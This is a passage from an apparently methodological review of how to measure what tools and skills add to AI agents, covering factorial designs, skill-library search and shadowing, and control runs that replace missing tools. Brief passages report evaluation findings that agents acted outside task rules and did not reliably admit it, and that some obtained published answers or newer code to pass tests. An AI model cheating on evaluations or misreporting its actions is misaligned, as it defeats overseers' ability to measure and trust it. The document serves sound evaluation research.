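The numbers of tasks are very small. In the astronomy program Celestia, the agent solved 12 of 33 tasks with neither skills nor references, 13 with skills, 12 with references and 16 with both, which looks like dependence. In the text editor TeXstudio, it solved 3 of 16 with neither and 4 in each of the other arms, which looks like overlap. Across all six applications, the +1.46 points are a net surplus of four tasks. The simplest reading is that skills and references each help a little and their effects add up.

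One task shows how a real dependence could arise. The agent had five turns to run a script in the mathematics program KAlgebra and calculate a result. With references alone, it used up its turns looking for the menu that loads scripts. With skills alone, it loaded the script but left the answer as an unevaluated formula. It finished the task only when it had both.

Interactions are harder to measure than ordinary effects because an interaction is a difference between two differences and contains the noise of both. If the noise in the four arms is independent and equally large, the evaluator needs twice as many tasks to measure the interaction as precisely as a single difference. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects, so detecting them in practice takes even more tasks.

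### A skill that helps on some tasks and hurts on others

A skill's effect can also depend on the task. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied an agent with 103 skills for AppWorld, a simulation of consumer apps such as email and payments. One skill requires the agent to check that names in a note match the user's contacts before it requests money. Its average effect on the success rate was near zero (−0.03). The estimated effect was as high as +0.50 on tasks about shared expenses, because the check caught ambiguous names, and as low as −0.67 on single-app tasks, because the agent wasted effort on irrelevant contacts.

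Deleting one skill at a time would have taken 104 arms. Wang and colleagues used 12. For each arm they built a random library, giving every skill a 40% chance of inclusion, and ran the agent on the same 15 tasks, for a total of 180 runs. They then calculated, for each skill and task:

effect = success rate in runs with the skill − success rate in runs without it.

A typical skill was present in about five of the 12 libraries. The other skills were chosen at random, so they should balance out on average between libraries with that skill and libraries without it. The same 180 runs therefore provide an estimate for every skill.

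The estimate is an average over libraries that contain about 40% of the other skills, so it may differ from the effect of deleting the skill from the full library. For the invented database and web search, the method would give each tool 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 points. Each tool's Shapley value is 17.5 points, and removing either tool alone lowers the score by 5 points.

The estimates for single tasks are also very noisy, with a standard error of up to 0.29. With that much noise, 15 estimates for a skill with no effect would typically span about one point from lowest to highest, and the contact-checking skill's estimates span 1.17. Wang and colleagues say that over 90% of the skills help on some tasks and hurt on others, but their simulation shows that nearly every skill would pass their test for this by chance.

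The better evidence comes from applying the estimates to 168 new tasks. Hiding the skills predicted to hurt on each task raised the success rate from 69.9% to 77.4%, while hiding the skills with the best scores lowered performance by 4.7 points. The estimates therefore seem informative when taken together, even though the figures of +0.50 and −0.67 for one skill are weak evidence about that skill.

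### How many arms it takes

A full factorial design needs 2ⁿ arms for *n* tools, which is 4 arms for two tools, 32 for five and 1,024 for ten. With 40 tasks and three runs per task, ten tools would require 122,880 runs.

Testing every combination is still manageable with five components. In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) ran all 32 combinations of tool use, planning, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection on a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The task was to answer questions that required looking up several facts. Adding structured reasoning to an agent with only tool use lowered the score from 0.284 to 0.217, but adding it to an agent that also had planning and reflection raised the score from 0.160 to 0.254. None of the largest reversals of this kind was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

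Liu also found that a model with no interactions, in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount, explains 91.6% of the variation among the 32 scores. But tool use alone accounts for about 86% of the variation, partly because agents without it also lacked the command for submitting an answer. The good fit is therefore weak evidence that the other four components don't interact.

With more tools, evaluators need a design that takes fewer runs, such as removing tools in groups by function. *CADFather* (2026) presents an agent that reconstructs computer models of machine parts. Removing the tool that proposes shapes by fixed rules lowered the score by 0.110, removing the optimizer lowered it by 0.006, and removing both lowered it by 0.114. The joint loss is almost exactly the sum of the separate ones, so there is no sign that either tool made up for the loss of the other. In the invented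 example of the database and web search, removing both tools would have shown the 35-point loss, while removing either one alone showed a loss of only 5. A group result doesn't identify which tool mattered, though. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) similarly notes that if a task becomes impossible after several tools are removed together, that doesn't prove each one was necessary.

A **fractional factorial design** runs a balanced selection of the possible combinations. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four additions to a coding agent: a retrieval tool, a validator, a memory sheet and a final check that stops the agent from submitting invalid files. Instead of all 16 combinations, the researchers ran the eight with an even number of additions (none, every pair, and all four). Each addition was present in four arms and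 absent from four, and each of the other three appeared equally often in both groups. Retrieval lowered the average score by 0.037, while the other additions changed it by 0.011 or less.

Those eight arms can't separate the interaction between retrieval and the final check from the interaction between the validator and memory, because the two produce exactly the same pattern. The selection also has no arm with three additions, so it doesn't directly show how removing one addition affects the full agent. Other balanced designs suit long lists from which only a few items are active at once. *TCARD* (2026) covers 15 prompt components with 21 configurations, each with three components switched on.

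The third option is to test **random subsets** of the tools, as Wang and colleagues do. Horovicz uses them to estimate Shapley values for eight tools from about 130 runs per question, rather than the 256 needed to test every subset. That method tests a fixed share of all possible subsets, so the number of runs still roughly doubles with each extra tool. It also scores each subset by how closely the agent's answer resembles the one it gives with every tool, so a tool that leads the agent to a wrong answer could look important. Testing a fixed number of subsets avoids the growth in runs, but 12 subsets are too few. Wang and colleagues calculate that 12 would detect a true effect of 0.30 for one skill on one task only 38.5% of the time, and that 50 would detect it 98% of the time.

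| Design | Arms for ten tools | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One tool removed at a time | 11 | Misses tools that cover for each other |
| One of four groups removed at a time | 5 | Doesn't separate the tools in a group |
| Fractional factorial | 32 | Confuses some interactions with others |
| Random subsets | Perhaps 50 | Gives noisy averages over many toolsets |
| Full factorial | 1,024 | Costs too much |

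Jarmak argues that removing one component at a time is usually enough to find the first unsupported claim about what a component contributes. This method is reasonable for a developer who suspects that a tool gets too much credit, but risky for a safety evaluator who wants to show that a tool contributes little, because each overlapping tool looks unimportant when only that tool is removed.

Combining the two smallest designs takes 15 arms for ten tools: the full agent, ten single removals and four group removals. If removing a group lowers performance by much more than the sum of the losses from removing each member alone, the tools probably overlap. If it lowers performance by much less, they probably depend on each other. The evaluator can then test a suspected pair with both tools, each tool alone and neither. Grouping works only if tools that can replace each other are in the same group,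 so a vulnerability database belongs with web search, even if the configuration file lists one under "security" and the other under "browsing".

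## Access, use and large skill libraries

Installing a vulnerability database gives an agent access to it, but the agent may never open it. An ablation that compares runs with and without the database measures the effect of access, which can be much smaller than the effect of use.

### Offering a treatment and taking it

Human trials have the same difficulty. In the Active Site laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of access to AI (the intention-to-treat effect), so they included people in the AI arm who barely used it. Dropping them would have undone the randomization, because people who choose to use AI may be keener or more skilled than those who don't.

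Trial statisticians can also estimate the effect among people who use the treatment only when someone offers it to them. Suppose the courier firm offers its navigation app to half the drivers at random. Drivers offered the app finish their rounds 6 minutes sooner on average, but only 60% of them open it. If the offer makes no difference to the other 40%, the saving comes entirely from the 60% who used the app, and they saved an average of 6 / 0.6 = 10 minutes.

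Some drivers in the control arm may find the app for themselves. The general formula allows for this:

effect among those who use it only when offered = intention-to-treat effect / (share who use it when offered − share who use it when not offered).

If 70% of drivers offered the app use it and 10% of control drivers do, about 10% of each arm would have used it without the offer. The offer changed the behavior of another 60%, so the divisor is again 0.6. The earlier contamination formula is the special case where everyone in the AI arm uses AI and a share *c* of the control arm does too.

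The ratio depends on several assumptions:

- The firm makes the offer at random, and one driver's offer doesn't affect another driver's round.
- The offer affects the result only through use of the app. A driver who hurries because the offer suggests the firm is watching would break this assumption.
- The offer leads some drivers to use the app and puts nobody off using it.

An ablation meets most of these assumptions. The evaluator deletes the skill from the control arm, so no control run can use it, and the divisor is the share of runs that load the skill when it is available. The weakest assumption is that access works only through use, because the agent sees the skill's description even when it doesn't load the skill. Tank and Nama's customs-duty question, where the model changed its answer without opening any skill, may violate this assumption. Zhang describes an extreme case in which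 the descriptions improve every run and the skills are useless. If the descriptions added 6 points and the agent loaded a skill in 30% of runs, the ratio would be 20 points per use, even though loading had no effect.

Zhang also points out that an agent may load a skill in one run of a task and ignore it in the next. The ratio therefore describes a group of runs rather than a fixed group of tasks. Something that happens early in a run, such as a mistake, may affect both whether the agent loads the skill and whether it succeeds.

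### Searching 34,198 skills

*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* measured how much of a skill's benefit remains as an agent gets less help finding it. The researchers collected 34,198 real skills from public repositories and ran 84 of the *SkillsBench* tasks three times each in every setting. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, each in a different harness.

In the easiest setting, the agent had the curated skills for its task and an instruction to load them all. In the second, it had the same skills but could decide whether to load them. In the third, the researchers added distractors, similar skills from the large collection, to bring the total to five. In the fourth, the agent had to search the whole collection and pick five skills itself. In the hardest setting, it searched a collection without the curated skills, so nothing in it had been written for these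 tasks.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-397B |
|---|---|---|
| Curated skills, forced loading | 55.4% | 41.2% |
| Curated skills, optional loading | 51.2% | 31.6% |
| Curated skills with distractors | 43.5% | 33.7% |
| Search, curated skills in the collection | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Search, curated skills removed | 38.4% | 19.7% |
| No skills | 35.4% | 20.5% |

Claude's 20-point gain shrank to 3 points, partly because Claude did not open skills it already had. When it was given curated skills and could choose which to load, it loaded at least one in 62% of runs and all of them in 49%. With distractors added, it loaded all the curated skills in only 31% of runs. When Claude had to search for skills, it loaded one in 44% of runs, and in only 16% when the collection held no curated skills.

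The search also missed skills. The best method let Claude write its own queries, combine keyword matching with matching by meaning, and refine the search after seeing the results. Its top five results contained 65.5% of the curated skills, while keyword search alone found 26.6%.

Searching also gives little benefit if the library has nothing suitable. *SkillFlow* (2025) tested a search system on *SkillsBench* with the right skills in the library. Success on the first attempt rose from 9.2% to 16.4%, compared with 19.5% when the agent received the right skills directly. The system did not improve results on Terminal-Bench, a general test of command-line work that the library did not cover well. On a later version of that test, however, searching the larger study's collection raised Claude's pass rate from 57.7% to 61.4% and Kimi's from 46.6% to 50.6%, while Qwen's fell from 44.7% to 44.2%.

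An agent can also improve the skills it retrieves. In one experiment, the agent attempted the task with the retrieved skills, noted what helped, and rewrote the skills before starting again. This raised Claude's pass rate from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but the rate barely changed when they were absent (38.4% before, 37.9% after). The practice attempt uses extra computation, so the gain cannot be attributed to better text alone.

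### The gain per use

Optional access to the curated skills raised Claude's pass rate by 15.8 points, and 62% of runs loaded a skill. Dividing the gain by that share implies an effect of about 25 points in runs that loaded one. Forced loading, which should make every run use a skill, raised the pass rate by only 20 points. The other two models showed different patterns.

| | Claude | Kimi | Qwen |
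|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from optional access | 15.8 points | 17.1 points | 11.1 points |
| Runs that loaded a skill | 62% | 86% | 74% |
| Implied gain per use | 25 points | 20 points | 15 points |
| Gain from forced loading | 20 points | 17 points | 21 points |

Claude may have loaded skills where they helped most, which would explain its result. The figures fit if the 62% of runs that loaded a skill gained 25 points and the other 38% would have gained only 11 had they loaded one. Alternatively, the skill descriptions alone may have helped. The figures fit equally well if seeing the descriptions added 9 points to every run and loading a skill added another 11. An arm with the descriptions but not the skills would help distinguish these explanations.

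Neither explanation easily fits Qwen, whose gain from forced loading exceeds its implied gain per use. The descriptions could account for this only if they lowered Qwen's pass rate by about 16 points, which is hard to believe. Qwen may have skipped skills on the tasks where it needed them most. Forced loading also differs from voluntary loading because the agent reads every curated skill instead of perhaps one, and the instruction to load them signals that they are relevant.

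Chance could explain much of this. Each pass rate comes from 252 runs, and by a rough calculation, the standard error of Claude's 5-point gap is up to 6 points. The ratio of gain to loading rate is even less reliable when few runs use the skill. In the hardest setting, dividing Claude's 3-point gain by its 16% loading rate gives 18 points per use, with a standard error of up to 26 points.

Without a control arm, comparing runs that used a skill with runs that didn't can be misleading. *Skill Following* (Cho and Park, 2026) gave 17 models a small library of coding or mathematics skills and let each model decide whether to search it. On one set of 80 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 31.6 points higher on the tasks where it retrieved a skill than on the others. But on the tasks where it retrieved a skill, it scored 9.1 points lower than it had without the library. It had mostly retrieved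 skills on tasks it found easy. The same-task comparison was negative for this model in all four sets of coding tasks, although Zhang's objection about selection within runs still applies to that comparison.

Cho and Park also split the effect of access into two parts:

effect of access = share of tasks with retrieval × effect on those tasks + share without retrieval × effect on those tasks.

The ratio used for the couriers assumes that the last effect is zero, but an evaluator with paired runs can calculate that effect. If it is clearly different from zero, the ratio is suspect, though the cause could be either the descriptions or the way the agent's choices divided the runs.

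The effect to measure depends on who will use the skill. A company that installs a skill for its customers and lets the agent decide whether to load it should measure the effect of access. A safety evaluator should force the agent to load the skill, because an attacker who knows about it can tell the agent to do so. If loading were optional, the skill could look harmless because the agent overlooked it.

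### Whether finding skills is the bottleneck

Li and colleagues reached an apparently different conclusion in *SkillsBench*, reporting that discovery is usually not the bottleneck. They counted a run as using a skill if the agent read or invoked at least one skill supplied for that task. Frequent use did not guarantee success, and many runs failed after the agent had opened a skill.

The studies disagree mostly because they differ in how much the agent had to discover. *SkillsBench* places a handful of relevant skills in the agent's working environment, which corresponds to the later study's optional-loading setting. In that setting too, missed loading explained little of the failure. Claude failed 48.8% of runs when loading was optional and 44.6% when it had to load every skill. Finding skills became the main problem only when the agent had to pick them out from distractors or search a large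 collection.

The two studies also measured skill use differently. Opening one of three skills counts as use in *SkillsBench*, but not as loading all the curated skills in the later study. The models and harnesses also differed, which affects loading. Kimi loaded a skill in 86% of runs and Claude in 62%, but forcing Kimi to load skills didn't improve its results, so its remaining failures must have had other causes.

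The curated skills were also unusually easy to recognize. Among the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues repeatedly found skill descriptions so specific that the agent immediately matched them to the task. Agents overlooked less visible skills. In the experiment where agents wrote their own skills, they never listed, read or mentioned them in 10 of the 12 runs examined in the Codex and Gemini harnesses.

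*How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* also objects that some curated skills nearly spell out the solution. In one task, the agent must find which river stations flooded on which days. The task's three skills explain how to download the water levels, give the address of the flood thresholds, and include code for counting the flood days. These skills may comply with the *SkillsBench* rule against leaked answers, since other flood tasks could use them. But few people searching a public library will find such a close match, so the forced-loading result applies to well-matched skills rather than typical ones.

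### Skill shadowing

Adding skills to a library can make an agent use the existing ones less. Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, call this skill shadowing. In one of their tasks, an agent had to count coins in a video of a Mario game. The library contained three helpful skills, but also one called "video-frame-extraction" whose description matched the request more closely. The agent chose that one in all 26 runs.

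They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on *SkillsBench* tasks, first with only the helpful skills and then with libraries of 52, 102 and 202 skills. With the libraries, the pass rate fell by 8, 14 and 21 percentage points respectively. The 95% interval for the 21-point drop was 15 to 27 points.

| What the agent loaded | Share of runs, helpful skills only | Share of runs, 202 skills | Pass rate, helpful skills only | Pass rate, 202 skills |
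|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only helpful skills | 88.0% | 52.6% | 52% | 45% |
| At least one other skill | 0% | 8.9% | – | about 9% |
| No skill | 12.0% | 38.5% | 12% | 7% |

Song and Wei divide the drop into two parts. If the agent had kept making the same choices and only the pass rates within each row had changed, the overall rate would have fallen by 0.88 × 7 + 0.12 × 5, or about 7 points. They attribute this part to the longer list of descriptions the agent reads. The remaining 14 points come from the agent loading the helpful skills less often. They conclude that poor selection is the main problem because the interval for its effect excludes zero (6 to 26 points), while the interval for the longer list includes it (−13 to 25).

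That conclusion depends heavily on Haiku. With 202 skills, Haiku loaded nothing in 66% of runs, up from 19%. Sonnet kept loading skills, but the share of its runs with a wrong one rose from 0 to 14%. Haiku therefore contributed fewer of the runs that loaded only helpful skills. Because Haiku is the weaker model, this raised the combined pass rate for those runs and hid part of the harm from the longer list. When the models are analyzed separately, selection accounts for about 17 points and the list for 9 with Haiku, compared with 4 and 11 with Sonnet. Averaged over the tasks, selection accounts for about 11 points and the list for 10, so the evidence doesn't show which matters more.

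The 21-point drop is also not what a typical user should expect. Song and Wei included only 38 combinations of task and model in which each helpful skill had raised the pass rate by at least 4 points, so every case had a gain that could be lost. As Zhang notes, they don't state whether they used separate runs to choose these cases and to measure the drop. If they used the same runs, lucky results would have inflated the starting pass rate. But that would produce a similar drop at every library size, and the drop they found kept growing as libraries got larger.

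Other studies also found that agents often ignore a useful skill when other skills are available. In *Skill-Use* (2026), correct choices fell most when the library grew from one skill to ten, and changed little between ten and 30. In most failures with the larger libraries, the agent loaded no skills. *SkillCoach* (2026) found that distractors lowered most agents' performance even though the right skills were still available. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score for choosing skills fell from 98 to 78.

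An evaluator should test a new skill inside the library the agent will have in deployment. A skill that adds 10 points when it is the only one installed may add only 3 in a library of 200 skills, because the agent seldom opens it. It may even lower the score on tasks where the agent opens it instead of a better one.

### The average skill and the best one

In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to compare three arms on each task: no skill, a curated skill, and automatic choice from an installed library. They have published the design but not yet the results. The gap between the curated and automatic arms will show how much agents lose by having to find the skill themselves.

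At most, curated access bounds what an agent can gain by choosing among the skills in the test. They describe it as an upper bound on what skills can contribute, but someone may write a better skill after the test. For an agent with an open-ended toolset, forced loading of a well-matched skill approximates what a good skill could add, while automatic search estimates what the current library adds. If forced loading adds 20 points, the best possible skill adds at least about that much, and perhaps far more.

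A safety evaluator also needs to distinguish the average skill from the best one, because an attacker only has to find one that works. Suppose a public library has 1,000 hacking skills, of which 999 do nothing and one raises an agent's success rate by 40 points. The average effect is 0.04 points, so a customer who installs skills at random can expect almost no benefit. A random sample of 50 skills has only a 5% chance of including the one that works.

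The effects of real skills also vary widely. Yang and Fan's web-development skills lowered pass rates on average, but one clearly helped on one project. In *SkillsBench*, the average gain was 16.6 points, but the ten tasks with the largest gains improved by an average of 67 points. In one of these tasks, detecting network intrusions, the pass rate rose from zero to 81.5%.

An evaluator who looks for the largest effect will usually overestimate it, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose an evaluator independently tests 100 useless skills, each with the 9-point standard error from the earlier 40-task example. The best will appear to add about 23 points. The evaluator should retest the leading candidates on new tasks and report only the retest results. The candidates should come from a determined search, like an attacker's, and include skills that experts have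 written for the purpose.

Any such result goes out of date quickly. Li and colleagues counted about 37,000 public skills in January 2026 and over two million a few months later, though some appear in more than one source. They dated 33,692 skills to April 7 alone, nearly as many as the search study's whole collection. An evaluator who reports what a public library adds should give the date of the copy used and keep the tasks, so that someone can repeat the search when the library has grown.

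## When control runs regain the missing tool

Public libraries contain so many skills that a control agent that can't open one may fetch another. It may also write its own, whereas participants in the control group of a human trial can't build their own chatbot. If the model learned in training what the missing tool would have returned, the agent may not need a substitute.

Removing a tool may therefore have no effect either because the tool is useless or because it is useful but easy to replace. A company deciding whether to renew its subscription can cancel in both cases, but the difference matters more to a safety evaluator. If an agent can replace a hacking tool within minutes, it has a dangerous ability that withholding the tool won't take away.

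Partial replacement shrinks the measured effect just as cheating does in a human trial.

### Reading the logs

An evaluator can use the logs of the control runs to see what the model did in place of using the tool, which can show which explanation is right. According to *assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a log holds the task instruction, the model's comments and reasoning, and every tool call and result.

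*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) is a useful example because it removed several things from the same agent. The agent received 100 fixes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and had to trigger the flaw that each fix repaired. The researchers tested two configurations, XHigh and Medium.

| What the researchers removed | XHigh | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 47% |
| Specialized command-line programs | 46% | 50% |
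| The debugger | 55% | 47% |
| The developers' notes on each fix | 39% | 36% |

Neither change in the second row is statistically significant, even though more than half of the successful solutions used the command-line programs when the agents had them. Without the programs, the agents wrote code that called the kernel directly, and they read more of the kernel's source code to work out how. In one case, an agent had used one of the programs to get around a mistake in its own code. Without the program, it read the source, found the mistake and corrected it.

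The researchers also looked for signs that agents had replaced the debugger, and found nothing comparable. They then read ten successful runs in which agents had used it. The agents mostly used it to confirm what they had already worked out, so the debugger seems to have contributed little on these tasks.

Removing the developers' notes lowered the success rate. The agents still had the code changes but could not fully reconstruct what the developers knew about how to trigger each flaw. Losing a note that contained little information made little difference.

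There is strong evidence that agents replaced the command-line programs, but little that they did so without loss. XHigh's score dropped 10 points, with a rough 95% interval from a 24-point loss to a 4-point gain, treating the two sets of runs as independent. Some of that drop may be chance, since a repeat of the unchanged XHigh setup scored 52% instead of 56%.

Working around a missing tool can also make an agent more expensive to run. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for reading selected parts of a program. Without it, they read whole files repeatedly. Qwen3-32B solved 7.8 percentage points fewer tasks and took in 41% more text, while GPT-5-mini solved 5.2 points fewer and took in 7.6% more. An evaluator who compares only pass rates will miss the increase in text. On a tighter budget, the agents might have been unable to do the extra reading and failed more tasks.

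Logs are less helpful when the model's memory substitutes for the missing tool, because an agent that remembers a flaw from its training can type the right command without looking anything up. Researchers can check for this by including tasks about flaws that became public after the model's training data ends. *Patch-to-PoC* found that success did not depend on whether a flaw became public before or after that date, so memory of particular flaws probably contributed little to the results.

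### Skills that agents write for themselves

As mentioned earlier, agents in *SkillsBench* did worse with skills they had written than with none, which seems to show that substitution is hard. Li and colleagues used two sessions per task. In the first, an agent studied the task and wrote one or more skills, but was told not to solve it. In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only those skills.

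| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The losses range from 8.1 to 11.5 points. Li and colleagues examined a few runs to find out why. In one task, converting a 3D model, the agent produced a correct file in the first session but left it in a temporary folder because it was not supposed to solve the task yet. It then kept writing the skill until the run ended. In another task, measuring vital signs by radar, the self-written skill left out a cross-check that the curated skill included, and its script did not flag an implausible result.

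The agents' tendency to overlook these skills in Codex and Gemini CLI can't explain a drop of 11 points, because an unopened skill should barely change the pass rate. Missing runs could account for at most about 3 points. Only a few runs were examined, and Li and colleagues had picked them for their extreme results, so much of the drop remains unexplained.

The size of the loss also depends on the benchmark version and how the skills are written. *SoK* (2026) cites an earlier version, in which self-written skills lowered the pass rate by only 1.3 points. According to *CoEvoSkills* (2026), the agent at that time wrote one to five documents in a single pass before starting the task, and nobody tested them.

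Testing and revising skills seems to make a large difference. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent passed 45.5% of *SkillsBench* tasks with no skill and 42.9% with simple self-written skills. It passed 56.4% with human-curated skills and 60.7% with skills that an automated process had repeatedly improved. These figures cannot be compared with those of Li and colleagues because, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns, the benchmark's tasks have changed between versions. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, similarly found that systems that test a new skill before adding it to their library usually beat systems that accept whatever the agent proposes.

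Even an untested substitute can recover part of a skill's benefit. In *Agent Skills Matter*, a model wrote skills from only a short description of each task type. Across five task types and six model-harness combinations, these skills raised the success rate by an average of 3.25 points, roughly a third of the gain of about 9 points from the real skills.

The losses in *SkillsBench* occurred when an agent had to write down advice in advance for a successor that might not read it. They are therefore poor evidence that withholding a skill would stop a determined attacker, who could keep testing and revising a substitute until it worked.

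### Tools that agents find for themselves

Agents did much better when they could download working software. In *RemoteEvolver*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that analyze satellite images. One agent started with a full set of tools and another with only the basic ones. In a practice phase, the second agent could search the code site GitHub and the model library Hugging Face for replacements, install them and check that they ran. The researchers then froze its tools and tested it on separate tasks.

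In one drought task, the agent with basic tools tried to outline a lake by separating light pixels from dark ones, and got the boundary wrong. After the practice phase, it had a downloaded model that could trace the shoreline.

The agents could also write skills during practice. Xu and colleagues tested tool-finding and skill-writing separately and together, using the model Qwen3.8 27B on two benchmarks.

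| Starting tools | Allowed during practice | Earth-Bench | OpenEarthAgent-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | No practice | 50.0% | 27.7% |
| Basic | No practice | 18.6% | 11.7% |
| Basic | Finding tools | 45.7% | 26.6% |
| Full set | Writing skills | 55.7% | 38.3% |
| Basic | Writing skills | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| Basic | Both | 47.1% | 30.9% |

The headline result is an average gain of 23.86 percentage points for agents with missing tools. That figure compares the last row with the second, so it includes the benefit of the new skills. Finding tools alone added 27.1 points on Earth-Bench and 14.9 on the other benchmark.

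When both agents practiced and wrote skills, the one with the full toolset led by 8.6 points on Earth-Bench and 7.4 on the other benchmark. By that comparison, the downloads made up for about three quarters of the loss on Earth-Bench and a little over half on the other. Each lead amounts to only six or seven tasks, since the percentages imply test sets of 70 and 94 tasks. The first and third rows show a smaller gap, with the agent that lost tools finishing within about 4 points of the full toolset on one benchmark and 1 on the other, but that comparison is less fair because the agent in the first row had no practice.

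These agents had two advantages over the skill writers in *SkillsBench*. They could copy models that other people had already trained, and they received feedback on their practice answers. On Earth-Bench, the gain from finding tools was about 34 points on test tasks that resembled the practice tasks and 7 on unfamiliar ones. On the second benchmark, the gain differed little between the two kinds of task.

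Models also varied a lot in their ability to find replacements. Of the 23 tools the researchers removed on Earth-Bench, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recovered 13, GPT-5.6 Luna recovered 12, and MiniMax M3 recovered one. Removing the same tool may therefore affect some agents much more than others.

### Deleting, forbidding and blocking

To keep a tool out of a control run, an evaluator can delete it, tell the agent not to use it, or block the places where the agent could get another. Each method also changes something else.

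**Deleting the tool** doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it can disable other parts of the system. In *OpenSage* (2026), agents build new tools out of existing ones. *OpenSage* couldn't test the ready-made toolkit separately from tool creation, because switching off tool creation and management would have made the toolkit unusable. It replaced the whole system with a plain terminal instead, in which an agent can still write programs. Deletion also shortens the prompt, because, as Jarmak points out, tool descriptions take up space before the agent starts work.

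**Forbidding the tool** works only if the agent obeys, but sometimes it is the only option. *Agent Skills Matter* studies how an outsider could reconstruct a company's secret skill by watching its agent work. An outsider can't uninstall a skill from someone else's server, so the control runs forbid the agent to use it. The main text reports no check that the agents obeyed.

That check is necessary. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested sometimes tried to act outside the task's scope or rules, and models did not reliably admit it when asked. The tool will look less useful than it is if an agent ignores the ban, and more useful if the agent interprets the ban too broadly and avoids writing any procedure of its own. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adds that when some models follow rules more faithfully than others,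 a test partly measures obedience.

**Restricting the network** stops downloads but also blocks ordinary work. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software packages, and sometimes to read documentation. CAISI now runs its coding tests offline, but lets agents in its cybersecurity tests install packages and visit approved sites. However, agents can also cheat by installing packages. Hamin and Edelman, who searched CAISI's logs for cheating, found that agents had solved software-repair tasks by obtaining newer versions of the code, sometimes through a package manager. This happened in at least 0.1% of the logs on that benchmark. On a hacking benchmark, agents found published answers online in at least 0.3% of the logs.

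Even when both arms have the same network rules, the result applies to an agent that can't look things up. The tool may be less useful to an agent that can.

*Patch-to-PoC* deleted the command-line programs, told the agents not to use them, blocked any attempt to run them, and checked the logs. The agents complied consistently. This is a good model for evaluators who control the agent's environment. However, the instruction is best left out if deletion and blocking are enough, because it tells the agent what is missing.

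### Carry-over between runs

A control run can also benefit from a tool that an earlier run used. The earlier run may have left a program in a shared cache or saved a note about what worked, and some harnesses load such notes automatically at the start of a session. This help shrinks the tool's measured effect. If the tool run comes second instead, it benefits from the control run's progress and the measured effect grows. Random ordering helps balance these errors, but it doesn't make the runs independent.

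In *SkillsBench*'s Claude Code runs, the session that wrote the skills shared a container with the session that used them. For a task about fixing a web page, the first session wrote a skill that named the faulty components and listed the labels the checker would look for. Because this skill gave away the answers, the agent passed every time with it, but it never passed with the curated skill. This was one of the few successes for self-written skills.

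Clearing an agent's memory doesn't erase progress stored in the target. When Sperisen and colleagues ran AI agents on RAND's hacking challenges, one model used progress that another model had already made, which saved time and money. Evaluators therefore have to reset the target too, although a real attacker might well find a system that is already partly compromised.

Dong and colleagues have designed *SkillBuffBench* to prevent carry-over in one set of runs and measure the effect of memory in another. With memory off, they follow these rules:

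- Every run gets a new session, a new working folder and a freshly reset environment.
- Runs don't share histories, caches or stored memories.
- If the harness can't switch its memory off, the run gets an empty one.
- The researchers collect the results and logs afterwards, but nothing goes back into a later run.

With memory on, the agent may use what it remembers from earlier successes. The three arms described earlier are run with memory on and off, so the results will show whether memory changes how much a skill adds. If a skill adds 15 points with memory off but only 3 with memory on, the agent's own notes have replaced most of the skill's benefit. The 3-point figure is the relevant one for a developer whose customers keep memory on.

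The design currently includes only four tasks, so even with 11 models and thousands of runs, the results will be weak evidence about other work. Dong and colleagues also plan to discard any run that tries to reach a blocked website. An agent without the skill may do this more often, particularly on hard tasks. If so, discarding those runs would raise the control arm's average and make the skill look less useful. Counting them as failures would make the skill look more useful than it is if some would have succeeded anyway. Dong and colleagues should therefore publish the number of runs they discard in each arm.

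### Contamination or counterfactual

The main disagreement is whether to stop control runs from replacing the missing tool. One argument for stopping them is that a control run with an equivalent tool isn't much of a control. Researchers can't learn what a flaw database contributes by comparing an agent that has one with an agent that has just built its own. Blocking substitutes also makes the control arm more like the internet-only arm of a human trial.

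The case for letting control agents replace the missing tool is that agents outside the laboratory will do the same. If an evaluator blocks every substitute and finds that a tool adds 30 points, a government might restrict the tool and achieve almost nothing. CAISI warns that rules that ban legitimate strategies can hide what a model could do in a realistic setting. It once forbade agents to look up "any additional information" about a software flaw. It now lets them download the affected program's source code, as a human researcher would, but still forbids published attack code and detailed analyses of the flaw.

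Both sides have a point, because they want to measure different things. Blocking substitutes measures the value of a function, such as looking up known flaws, while allowing them measures the value of one product that performs it. In the *RemoteEvolver* tests where every agent practiced and wrote skills, the function of the missing tools added 31 points on Earth-Bench and 17 on the other benchmark. Those particular tools added only about 9 and 7 points when the agent could look for others.

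Evaluators should report both figures when they can, which takes one arm with the tool and two without it. If both are large, the tool matters and is hard to replace. If only the first is large, the agent needs the function but can get it elsewhere. If both are close to zero on tasks that could have shown a difference, the tool probably contributes little.

A published answer to the test counts as contamination on either view. Real attackers may find a public hacking tool, but they are unlikely to find a walkthrough for the particular network they are attacking. Evaluators should therefore block published solutions to the test in every arm, even when they allow everything else.

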